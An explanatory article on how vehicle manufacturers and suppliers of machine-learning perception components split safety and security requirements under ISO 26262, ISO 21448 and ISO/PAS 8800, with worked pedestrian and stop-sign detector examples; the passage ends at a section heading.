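# Safety and security requirements between suppliers of machine-learning components and vehicle manufacturers

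## How a vehicle maker comes to rely on a supplier's trained model

Vehicle manufacturers buy many of a car's parts from other companies under written requirements, which state what a part must do, under which conditions, and often how the supplier has to show that it does. This works well for a brake disc, because the buyer can measure it against a drawing. It works less well for a component that contains machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Such a component gives the right answer most of the time, but nobody can list beforehand all the cases in which it will give a wrong one, and the company that trained it usually keeps the details to itself. The manufacturer must still argue that the finished vehicle is acceptably safe and secure.

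A good example to follow from one company to the next is a camera system that detects pedestrians and brakes the car when the driver does not react.

### From the manufacturer down to the annotator

The original equipment manufacturer (OEM), or simply the manufacturer, sells the finished car and makes the safety claim for it. It buys the camera system directly from a Tier 1 supplier. The Tier 1 buys parts of the system, such as a chip or the trained model that finds pedestrians in the image, from Tier 2 suppliers. Mobileye, which makes chips and vision software for driver assistance, earned about 91% of its 2025 revenue from its EyeQ chips, which it sold to manufacturers mainly through Tier 1 suppliers. An annotation company supplies the training examples, which its staff make by drawing boxes around the pedestrians in large numbers of recorded images. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad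 and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 people from companies along this chain and from research institutes, classes the annotation company as a Tier 2 as well.

The manufacturer starts with what its engineers know about the car, including how hard it brakes, how high behind the windscreen the camera will sit, and in which countries dealers will sell it. The requirements they send to suppliers can still be very vague. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at three manufacturers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish automotive industry. One interviewee, who works on vision systems, complained of receiving very abstract requirements from customers, such as that the product should "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". The interviewee then breaks such a demand down until each component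 has a requirement it can meet.

The Tier 1 supplier knows the lens, the processor and the signal that reaches the brakes, but the company that trained the model knows which images it was trained on and which ones it still fails on. That company has commercial reasons to keep this information private. A system safety engineer told Heyn and colleagues that a supplier's development details are intellectual property, so a customer normally sees them only in joint reviews on site.

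The annotators may know least about the purpose of their work. A machine-learning expert at a Tier 1 supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things. The same study found instructions so vague that nobody could tell whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. A decision that directly affects the manufacturer's safety claim can therefore fall to someone who has a few seconds for each image and does not know that a car's braking will depend on the label.

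Even companies that want to share what they know have trouble doing so. Eric Knauss, who leads a research project on the subject that includes Volvo Cars as a partner, says in Chalmers' *New collaborative project aims to solve safety issues with autonomous vehicles* that the industry struggles to formulate these requirements because the disciplines have very different languages. Some buyers have changed how they choose suppliers. One interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that the company had passed over the cheapest bidder, and perhaps the most accurate one, for a supplier with whom it could have a dialogue and make changes without reopening the commercial negotiation each time.

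### Three causes of one missed pedestrian

Suppose the car hits a woman who is crossing the road at dusk, and the log shows that the system never registered her.

A memory cell in a camera's processor could fail and corrupt an image before it reaches the model. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from such malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It is the subject of ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the series, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, and a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour because of a fault. The series covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as those caused by a programming mistake.

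A vehicle can also fail to brake for a pedestrian when every part works as built, because the model is not good enough. It may, for example, give too low a score to a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies include gaps in the specification as well as poor performance, so SOTIF also covers a failure to recognise a person in a wheelchair if nobody specified that the system should do so.

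Finally, an attacker may have caused the collision on purpose, by replacing the camera's software or by showing the camera a pattern that the model misreads. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a joint standard from ISO and the engineering association SAE International, defines cybersecurity as a condition in which assets are sufficiently protected against threat scenarios. An asset is anything of value, such as the camera's software, and a threat scenario is a potential cause of its compromise. In this standard, risk combines how feasible an attack is with how much damage or physical harm it would do.

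The distinction matters to whoever writes the requirements, because evidence about one cause is weak evidence about the others. A processor with excellent self-diagnosis will report no error when a poor model running on it overlooks people, and good results on ordinary test images do not show how the model responds to an image designed to fool it. ISO therefore excludes from the SOTIF standard both cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Machine learning makes malfunction harder to separate from poor performance. Wrongly labelled training images, for example, are a development mistake, much like a programming error, but the result is a model that performs badly. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer document on the safety of AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which engineers use together with the two older safety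 standards.

### From hazard to safety requirement

Safety work on the braking function starts with its hazards, the ways it could cause harm. Automatic braking has at least two. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard when nobody is there, causing the car behind to run into it. Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. This is typically the manufacturer's job, according to *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, a guide from Aptiv, a large supplier. The engineers judge how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter (exposure), and whether the people involved could still avoid the harm by reacting in time (controllability).

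For each hazard that matters, they write a safety goal, which is a requirement for the whole vehicle, such as "the system shall not brake the car hard when nothing is in its path". Each goal has an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). ISO defines four, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The level below A, QM (quality management), is not an ASIL and means that ordinary quality processes suffice.

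The two hazards of this function can have different levels. A driver who is watching the road can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but the driver behind has little chance to react to a sudden stop. A manufacturer may therefore rate unwanted braking as the worse malfunction in a driver-assistance product. In a car without a driver, that reasoning no longer applies, and a missed pedestrian becomes far more serious, although the camera and the model may be the same.

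Engineers next divide each safety goal into safety requirements on the camera, the model, the control software and the brakes, and each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL. The ASIL determines how rigorous the development must be, for instance which analyses and tests the supplier must perform. The series also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, but a trained model's mistakes are not hardware failures, so these targets do not cover them. An ASIL B rating therefore does not specify how many pedestrians the model may miss.

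### How developers train a model and count its errors

A detection model is essentially a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an image and outputs boxes, each with a score for how strongly the model indicates a pedestrian at that spot. During training, a program compares these boxes with those drawn by annotators, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of images. Heyn and colleagues explain that the software infers its rules from the data, so nobody writes rules about features such as legs or height, and if the data are biased, the model learns the bias. The model is also largely opaque. According to Skoglund and colleagues, engineers cannot inspect it or apply formal methods to determine whether it fulfils the safety requirements.

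Much therefore depends on testing. The developers keep some labelled images out of training, then run the trained model on them and compare its output with the labels. A hypothetical test might use 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show a pedestrian in the car's path.

| | Model reports a pedestrian | Model reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present (1,000 images) | 960 true positives | 40 false negatives |
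| No pedestrian present (9,000 images) | 240 false positives | 8,760 true negatives |

A false negative is a missed pedestrian, and a false positive is a report of a pedestrian who is not there. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model detected, 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. Precision is the share of its reports that were real, 960 out of 1,200, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that were correct, 97.2%, but that number is close to useless here, since a model that never reported a pedestrian would reach 90%.

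Developers choose a threshold, the score above which a box counts as a report. Lowering it recovers some of the 40 missed pedestrians but adds false alarms, each of which could make the car brake unnecessarily. Raising it does the reverse. Choosing the threshold therefore means weighing one of the manufacturer's two hazards against the other, and the people who choose it may work two companies away from those who analysed the hazards.

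Precision also depends heavily on where the car drives. In the test, one in ten images contained a pedestrian, but on a quiet road it might be one in a thousand. If the model makes errors at the same rates there, then among 100,000 images it will detect 96 of the 100 that show a pedestrian and raise about 2,660 false alarms, so its precision will fall from 80% to about 3.5%. Both precision and recall are calculated as if the labels were correct. If the annotators left construction workers unmarked in the test images as well, ignoring them does not lower the model's measured recall.

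### The safety claim belongs to the vehicle

The component alone does not determine whether a recall of 96% is good enough. A camera records the same pedestrian many times. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so with 30 images a second it moves less than half a metre between images, and an isolated miss has almost no effect. But if the 40 misses all concern small children in dark clothing, the model may overlook such a child in every image until the collision, even though the test result is still 96%.

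The conditions of use matter just as much. Engineers state them in the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which they intend a function to work. A model that a supplier has tested thoroughly in cities by day can make a car unsafe if the manufacturer uses it to brake for pedestrians on unlit country roads. Such a mismatch can arise without carelessness. Heyn and colleagues found that the companies do not entirely know the ODD at the outset and discover it together during development, as analysis reveals situations that the system cannot handle and engineers restrict the function in response.

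Conversely, a vehicle can be acceptably safe with an imperfect model inside it. Skoglund and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a simple monitor, without any machine learning, watches a complex component and blocks its output if it leaves a safe range. In their example, a learned model estimates the charge of a car battery, and a monitor that reads voltage and temperature can override the estimate before the battery overheats. The strict safety requirements then fall on the monitor, which engineers can check by established methods. They add that the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every way that component can fail.

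Pedestrian detection only partly meets the condition. A monitor can cut short braking that goes on too long, but it cannot detect a pedestrian the camera missed. The car needs another source of information for that, such as radar or an attentive driver, and the supplier of the camera model does not control either of these.

The manufacturer has to bring all of this together in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how much work this can take under favourable circumstances. A group from industry and academia built SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator, and published the complete safety case for its learned detector. The safety case was large even though they gave SMIRK a minimal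 operational design domain (ODD).

That group had access to its own model and code. A manufacturer that buys a detector must make the same kind of argument for real roads, but other companies hold much of the evidence. "It's not good enough to just believe what our supplier says", one interviewee told Heyn and colleagues. With possible lawsuits in mind, the interviewee wanted to know how the promised performance was possible and what data had gone into the model.

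## What safety standards require manufacturer and supplier to agree

A manufacturer that does not want to rely on a supplier's word must agree with the supplier, before development starts, on what evidence it will see. What else the two companies must settle depends on how the manufacturer buys the component. It can order one for a particular car and give the supplier its own safety requirements, or buy an existing one that the supplier built to the requirements it expected future customers to have. ISO 26262 has rules for both cases, and since December 2024 ISO/PAS 8800 has extended them to components that use AI.

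### Ordering a component for a particular car

When a manufacturer orders a camera system, its engineers turn the safety goals into technical safety requirements for the supplier. Several suppliers usually work at the same time. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur et al., 2018) describes a driver-assistance system whose sensors, brake and engine controllers come from several companies, while the manufacturer is responsible for the whole system. Each company has its own schedule, but none can derive safety requirements until the safety goals exist, so one late document can delay several companies.

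ISO 26262 requires customer and supplier to organise this work in a development interface agreement (DIA). Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), a podcast episode for safety engineers, goes through the eleven items the agreement must contain.

The manufacturer and supplier each name a safety manager. Together they decide which of the standard's activities they can skip or do differently, and write down why the product stays safe. A company that delivers only software, for example, can leave out the part on hardware. For every remaining activity, they record who carries it out, who is accountable and who gives support or receives information. They list documents and other information and record whether each will be shared as the original file, as a summary, in an online review or not at all. They describe the processes and tools for working together, including how they share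 confidential material. They also agree who performs the safety validation, which checks whether the safety concepts reduce the risk enough. The manufacturer normally does this, with help from a sensor supplier. They plan the functional safety assessment of the supplier's work and the report on it, and agree that an auditor chosen by the customer may visit the supplier's premises.

Frese and colleagues add a date for each exchange and a depth of review, which can be a spot check, a full technical review or formal approval. They also recommend listing the documents the supplier will not hand over, so the manufacturer at least knows they exist. For security work, the companies need a separate cybersecurity interface agreement, which the German automotive association VDA includes in its overview of documents for customer and supplier.

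During the project, an assessment team from the manufacturer examines the supplier's work and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Frese and colleagues advise such teams to read engineering documents, not just process descriptions and presentations. The team can compare each of the manufacturer's technical safety requirements with the supplier's version, then spot-check the detailed software and hardware requirements below it. This works well for conventional software, but a spot check of a trained model can go no deeper than the data and the test results.

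The remaining item in the agreement is a set of target values for how well the hardware design handles faults that are dangerous on their own and faults that stay hidden until a second one occurs. The customer normally sets these values and the supplier confirms them. None of the eleven items requires a similar target for a model's errors. The clause is in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which explicitly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. Two companies can therefore have a complete agreement under ISO 26262 that doesn't include a figure for recall.

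The manufacturer and supplier could add a performance requirement of their own. But Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, point out that ISO 26262 is based on resolving every error that engineers identify. Their example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within one metre along the road. Intensive enough testing of a perception system will always find cases that violate this requirement, so a supplier that accepts it as an ordinary safety requirement cannot meet it.

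According to the podcast Applied FuSa, companies often reduce the agreement to a table of work products (the documents and other results that the standard calls for) and who is responsible for each. Such a table omits the activities behind each document, the hardware targets and the tools for collaboration, which ISO also asks for. Applied FuSa also advises companies to finish the agreement by the start of the project at the latest. This is sound advice for a brake controller but awkward for a learned component, because the companies may discover only during development which conditions it works in.

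### Buying a component built on assumptions

A supplier that wants to sell the same detector to several manufacturers cannot wait for each one's safety goals. It instead develops a safety element out of context (SEooC), the ISO 26262 term for a safety-related element that is not developed for a specific vehicle system. The supplier assumes the requirements a customer would probably have set and develops the component to meet them.

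The buyer receives these assumptions with the product. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a guide from a testing company, lists assumptions about the component's use, such as the ASIL, the timing and the safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, and about its surroundings, such as interfaces and environmental limits. The supplier also provides its safety requirements, its safety analyses and evidence that the component meets the requirements under the assumed conditions. A safety manual explains how to integrate, configure and test the component. The integrator is the company that builds the component into a larger system. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a chip maker's safety documentation, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use.

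Suppose a supplier sells a pedestrian detector tested up to 50 metres. Its safety manual assumes that the car drives no faster than 60 km/h while the function is active, that the brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s², and that full braking begins half a second after detection. At 60 km/h, the car then travels about 8 metres before braking and 28 metres while braking, which leaves a margin of about 14 metres.

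A manufacturer now wants the same detector for a car that will brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 80 km/h. Its engineers check the manual and find that the brakes and the delay match, but the speed does not. At 80 km/h the car travels 11 metres before braking starts and 49 metres while braking, about 60 metres in all. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 50 metres, the car will still be doing about 37 km/h when it reaches them.

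The mismatch starts a formal change procedure with an impact analysis. According to Embitel, an engineering services company, the integrator may do nothing if the difference is acceptable for the safety goals. Otherwise, someone has to change the vehicle function, the safety concept or the component. An impact at 37 km/h is clearly not acceptable, so a change is needed here.

Here the manufacturer could restrict the function to 70 km/h, at which the car stops in about 48 metres. It could add a radar that finds pedestrians further away, which would require a new safety argument for the two sensors together. Or it could ask the supplier to extend the range. At 60 metres a pedestrian covers about 30% fewer pixels than at 50, so the supplier would need more images of distant pedestrians and would probably have to retrain the model. It would also have to repeat the old tests, because a retrained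 model can get worse at distances where it used to do well.

This mismatch was easy to find because the supplier had written the speed down. A mismatch is harder to find when it comes from an assumption nobody noticed making. For example, the supplier may have recorded all its training images from passenger cars, with the camera at about 1.3 metres, and never thought to mention it. A manufacturer of delivery vans could then check every line of the manual and still install the camera at a height that none of the training images were taken from.

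### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI systems in safety-related vehicle functions. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. It adapts or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

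ISO states in the introduction that it cannot prescribe in detail how to reach an acceptably low risk, because applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. It offers principles that a company can use to build the assurance argument for its own project. The document therefore gives suppliers no recall figure that counts as safe. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both this document and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

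Work on the AI system starts with the safety requirements that vehicle-level engineers have allocated to it. The developers define its input space, the range of inputs for which it has to work. From both, they derive more detailed AI safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they should also draw on functional requirements, safety analyses and any insufficiencies that appear in operation. They repeat this process as they learn more, and the requirements and input space may change several times.

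ISO also requires the AI system's developers to tell whoever is developing the larger system around it if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. When a different company is developing the larger system, the supplier therefore has to disclose its product's known weaknesses to that company. The eleven items of the development interface agreement include no comparable requirement, although the companies can include one under the information they exchange.

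### The stop-sign example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies the procedure to a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

The vehicle's safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. They then use the number of signs it will pass in those miles to work out the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system architect must also specify how many of those frames the detector must find it in before the car can respond safely. The distance at which detection is required follows from the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance, much as in the pedestrian example. The resulting requirement is for the component to detect a stop sign on the planned path, in the right place,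 in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

Another requirement limits the position error to 1.2 metres, because the car could otherwise obey a sign meant for a different road. The requirement on false alarms is that, where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this allows a false detection in 99% of such frames, but Hawkins presumably means that the component must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of them. Even then, at 30 frames a second, the component could report a nonexistent sign about every three seconds, and the software that combines the frames would have to discard nearly all of these reports. A specialist made this wording error in a published example, so a hurried purchase specification could contain a similar one.

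The developers now need a requirement they can measure on labelled images. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines recall, precision and how closely the model's boxes match the annotators', and requires at least 0.90. The model must reach this score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. Somebody still has to justify that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, which involves converting the overlap between boxes in an image into metres on the road. Hawkins explains this step but gives no figures for it. The justification matters because good box positions can make up for missed signs in a combined score.

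Under the data requirements, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show road signs used in the UK, and annotators must draw each box around the whole sign, even when something hides part of it. The dataset must contain the same number of examples of each sign, and examples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. The last requirement is hard to meet because the six conditions, with three or four levels each, give 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads with 43 kinds of sign, but one image of every kind in every combination would take more than 74,000. Hawkins removes signs that do not apply in the UK, argues that the German camera is comparable to the car's, and adds synthetic images where there are too few with heavy rain.

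People who took no part in development then prepare a separate set of images for verification. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins notes that such a finding may lead the developers to renegotiate the requirements, for instance so that the system only has to work up to a certain level of fog. If a supplier made the model, its test result would then change what the manufacturer can sell. The car would have to recognise when the fog is too thick and respond safely.

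The work products that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for at each stage record these decisions.

| Stage | Main work products | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Input space definition, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies | Operating conditions and image format; limits on missed signs, false alarms and position errors; weakness in thick fog |
| Design | Architecture, development process, implemented component | An existing type of detection model, with weights from an autonomous truck as a starting point; a log of design decisions |
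| Data | Dataset lifecycle, dataset requirements, evidence from safety analyses of the data | Five data requirements; checks on the German images |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated AI system, validation report | Test results on separately prepared images, including the haze limit |

Hawkins does not divide the work between companies, so a manufacturer and a supplier would have to do so in their development interface agreement. The usual table will not help them much because it lists the work products of ISO 26262 and has no row for dataset requirements or known insufficiencies.

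### The parts that stay under ISO 26262

An AI system also contains ordinary software and runs on ordinary hardware. Skoglund and colleagues recommend first deciding which parts ISO 26262 still covers. The AI model and the AI system as a whole fall under ISO/PAS 8800. A pre-processing component without AI stays under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system.

In the stop-sign example, conventional software could resize the images, even out the brightness and reject any that are too dark or too noisy. Engineers would develop and test this software under ISO 26262. The same standard covers random processor failures and programming faults in the platform on which the model runs, which Hawkins does not address. The purchased camera therefore contains parts under two sets of rules. A buyer who receives an ISO 26262 assessment of the camera should ask whether it covers anything beyond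 the hardware and the conventional software.

The parts also depend on each other. The model receives reasonably clear images only because the pre-processing filter rejects the others. If different companies supply the filter and the model, a small change to the filter can invalidate the model's test results.

### The missing step from vehicle risk to component target

Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. They argue that those two standards don't provide a way to do this for automation at Level 3 and above. ISO 26262 is poorly suited to components that sometimes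 fail without being faulty. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk target down into component performance, but gives only vague guidance on how to do it.

They do not see the same problem in driver assistance, and use lane keeping to explain why. A violent steering movement would be too much for the driver to correct, so engineers add a simple limiter on the steering and develop it to ASIL D. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so a target for the whole vehicle is enough, such as one failure in 1,000 hours. Engineers can demonstrate this in road tests without setting a target for the camera. At Level 3 the driver is no longer watching, so safety depends mostly on the perception components.

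ISO accepts the premise of the criticism, since the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 places hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope and assigns it to the vehicle level. Clause 9 has about 15 pages on deriving AI safety requirements, including about a page on metrics, measurements and the design of thresholds, and an annex describes typical performance metrics. This can help a supplier turn a requirement into something measurable, but the derivation starts from requirements that the AI system has already received, so the criticism stands. The stop-sign example illustrates this, because Hawkins mentions a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles without giving the number, and shows no calculation for the 95%.

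ISO can reasonably leave this step to the manufacturer, which knows the rest of the car. But the manufacturer also gets little guidance and may not give the supplier a usable target. The supplier then has to assume one, even when it is developing the component to order. It would do well to write the assumption down and have the customer confirm it, as it would for a component developed out of context.

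Werling and colleagues fill the gap with their own statistical framework. The international committee on AI safety in vehicles is also working on the subject. The German standards body DIN lists a project called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which began in June 2026 and will lead to a technical report. Technical reports provide information but set no requirements.

### Which editions apply in December 2026

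The 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 is still current. In October 2026, ISO registered a project for the vocabulary of a new multi-part ISO 8800 series, so a full standard is at an early stage.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 currently applies. A draft of the new Part 8, which contains the rules on development interface agreements, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, and voting runs into January 2027. UL, a testing and certification company, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would be published in 2027. It also expected a software part better suited to machine learning, guidance on handling training data, and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800. But the scope of the draft Part 8 still excludes nominal performance, so the new edition is unlikely to require manufacturer and supplier to agree on a model's error rates.

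ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series on functional safety and AI for all industries, is also unfinished. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the series covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. It will supplement each industry's functional safety standards, so a car manufacturer would still need ISO 26262.

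Applied FuSa advises companies to give the exact version of any internal process they cite in a development interface agreement, so that a later revision does not change what they signed. Because so many documents are under revision, companies should also give the edition of each standard they cite, and agree who pays for the extra work if the manufacturer wants to move to a newer edition during the project.

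## Writing a requirement for a model that has no complete specification

Whichever edition of a standard the two companies cite, someone still has to write down what the detector must do. Werling and colleagues pointed out that no trained model can satisfy the obvious requirement, "the detector shall detect every pedestrian". The manufacturer can fix this by requiring a percentage, such as 97% of pedestrians. The deeper problem is that nobody can fully define what the detector has to find.

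### Why nobody can define a pedestrian

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot. That excludes people in wheelchairs, so the specification could say "person" instead. But "person" also covers the driver of an oncoming car and the passengers in a bus, so the specification would then have to exclude them. A supplier and a manufacturer can settle such questions with a long enough list, but no list can specify what all these people look like to a camera, or which arrangements of a million pixels show a person and which show a coat on a hanger.

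Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that developers use machine learning for perception because perception tasks are hard to specify completely. Rules only partly capture a human category such as "pedestrian", and the rest has to come from examples. ISO 26262, however, assumes that engineers can specify a component completely and then check each design step against its specification.

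Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262 remains usable without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half do, even if engineers can understand how the component works inside. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the model, only about a quarter of the verification methods remain usable, but 97% of the testing methods do. A manufacturer that buys a closed model has to rely on testing anyway, so even an incomplete specification is very useful to it.

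A complete definition of a pedestrian is possible in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the developers could list every pedestrian their system would encounter because all of them came from a catalogue of eight figures: men and women in three styles of clothing, a child and a male construction worker.

### Specifying the part that can be specified

For real roads, Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers write the strongest partial specification they can and add requirements on the training and testing data.

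The manufacturer and supplier should first check whether they need machine learning. They need it to meet the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but not "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar or a laser scanner with conventional software can find obstacles. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the second requirement is stricter but easier to specify. It is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting anyone, but not for one that must choose which of two obstacles to hit. It could also make the car brake hard for every drifting plastic bag.

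A partial specification is a constraint that all of the model's answers must satisfy, including its answers to images nobody has collected yet. Write *I* for an image and *F(I)* for the model's answer. Then for every image:

*if I meets the precondition, then I and F(I) together meet the postcondition.*

A complete specification would leave exactly one permissible answer for each image, but a partial one may leave several. For a detector that answers yes or no, Salay and Czarnecki suggest several kinds of constraint:

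- **A sufficient condition** picks out clear cases. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is a pedestrian. A wheelchair user does not fit this description but is still a pedestrian, so it cannot serve as a definition.
- **A necessary condition** rules objects out. Pedestrians are less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, so anything taller is something else.
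- **An invariant** is a change to the image that should not change the answer. If *g* shifts the picture one pixel to the right, then *F(g(I)) = F(I)*. Snow or a different season should not change the answer either.
- **A constraint from context** uses the surroundings. A figure inside a shop window may be a mannequin, for instance.

The conditions hold only with high likelihood. The mannequin has all the limbs required by the sufficient condition, but it is not a pedestrian. Engineers can still use the conditions to find wrongly labelled images, generate new test images or check the detector while the car is driving. For example, when the detector is unsure about an object, the car can treat anything under 8 feet as a pedestrian.

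At least one company in the industry already uses a simple constraint of this kind. *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems* (Jakobsson and Rohacova, 2024) quotes a system design engineer whose team defines a person by a minimum and maximum size, because children and wheelchair users occupy a smaller area than standing adults.

The condition about limbs has a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. It expresses "pedestrian" in terms of "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", which nobody can define in pixels either. To check the condition, a program needs a way to recognise these parts, which will usually be another trained model. Salay and Czarnecki suggest fitting a wire-frame model of the body to the image, although that model also learns partly from examples. Invariants largely avoid the problem, because a tester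 can shift or darken a picture without identifying body parts in it.

The data requirements have to make up for what the partial specification leaves open. Salay and Czarnecki ask for data that cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous.

### The York pedestrian-crossing requirements

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York, gives an example of well-formed requirements for a detector. In the example, a self-driving car must stop at a British crossing in daylight if a pedestrian is crossing. From this, the paper derives five requirements for the object detector and gives a reason for each.

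| | Requirement on the detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RQ1 | When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position | The car must decide by then if it is to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| RQ1.1 | Miss an object in no more than 1 in 5 frames | Computing power is limited, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
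| RQ1.2 | Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position | This leaves enough safety margin |
| RQ2 | Perform as required in all situations within the ODD | Outside it, the car enters a safe state or hands over to a driver |
| RQ3 | Perform as required despite defined failures of other components | Camera lenses, for example, get scratched |

RQ1 to RQ1.2 concern performance, and RQ2 and RQ3 concern robustness, which means maintaining performance when conditions change. "Close to" the crossing means within one metre. None of the five mentions machine learning, so a manufacturer could also give them to a supplier of conventional software. They cover only missed pedestrians, because Gauerhof and colleagues chose to exclude unnecessary stops. A purchase specification would also need to limit false alarms, because otherwise a detector that reported people at every empty crossing could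 pass.

Giving the reasons for a requirement lets the other company check its numbers. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking takes off 20 km/h every second, so a car stops from 60 km/h in three seconds, and they conclude that it needs about 50 metres. But 50 metres is how far the car would travel in three seconds without slowing down. A car that brakes evenly averages half its initial speed and stops in 25 metres. A supplier could not have found this mistake from the 50-metre figure alone. The mistake is on the safe side, but it makes the supplier detect people at twice the necessary distance, which is much harder.

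RQ1.1 can be read in two ways. If it applies to every group of five frames, the detector can never miss the same person twice in a row. If it is an average, the detector may miss 60 frames in ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second, and those 60 may be consecutive. A car moving at 60 km/h would then travel 33 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

SMIRK's developers adapted these requirements and removed the ambiguity. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, their detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. A second requirement allows it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If misses occur at random, a detector that misses 7% will miss a pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of sequences, but only 1% may fail. To stay within that 1%, it would need a miss rate of about 3%. A supplier that designed for 7% could therefore unexpectedly violate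 the first requirement.

Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of street videos, and compared it with their requirements. For RQ1, they measured the miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm levels. It was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are typically far away. They could not test RQ1.1 because they had no complete processing chain to run the detector in. They could not show that the model met RQ2 because the videos came from only five places, and they had no images from worn cameras for RQ3.

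The JAAD data did not meet their requirements either. Most of the people in it are much closer than 50 metres. It contains no British crossings, fog or people with umbrellas, and Gauerhof and colleagues found no people with disabilities in it. An average score on JAAD would not have revealed these gaps.

Several of the data requirements ask for a "sufficient range" of, for example, weather or pedestrians. The SMIRK team found "sufficient" too vague and used wording such as "the complete range" and "all angles" instead. That wording works for eight pedestrian figures in a simulator, but a supplier cannot collect every angle and every kind of weather on a real road, just as its model cannot detect every pedestrian.

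### One requirement in six forms

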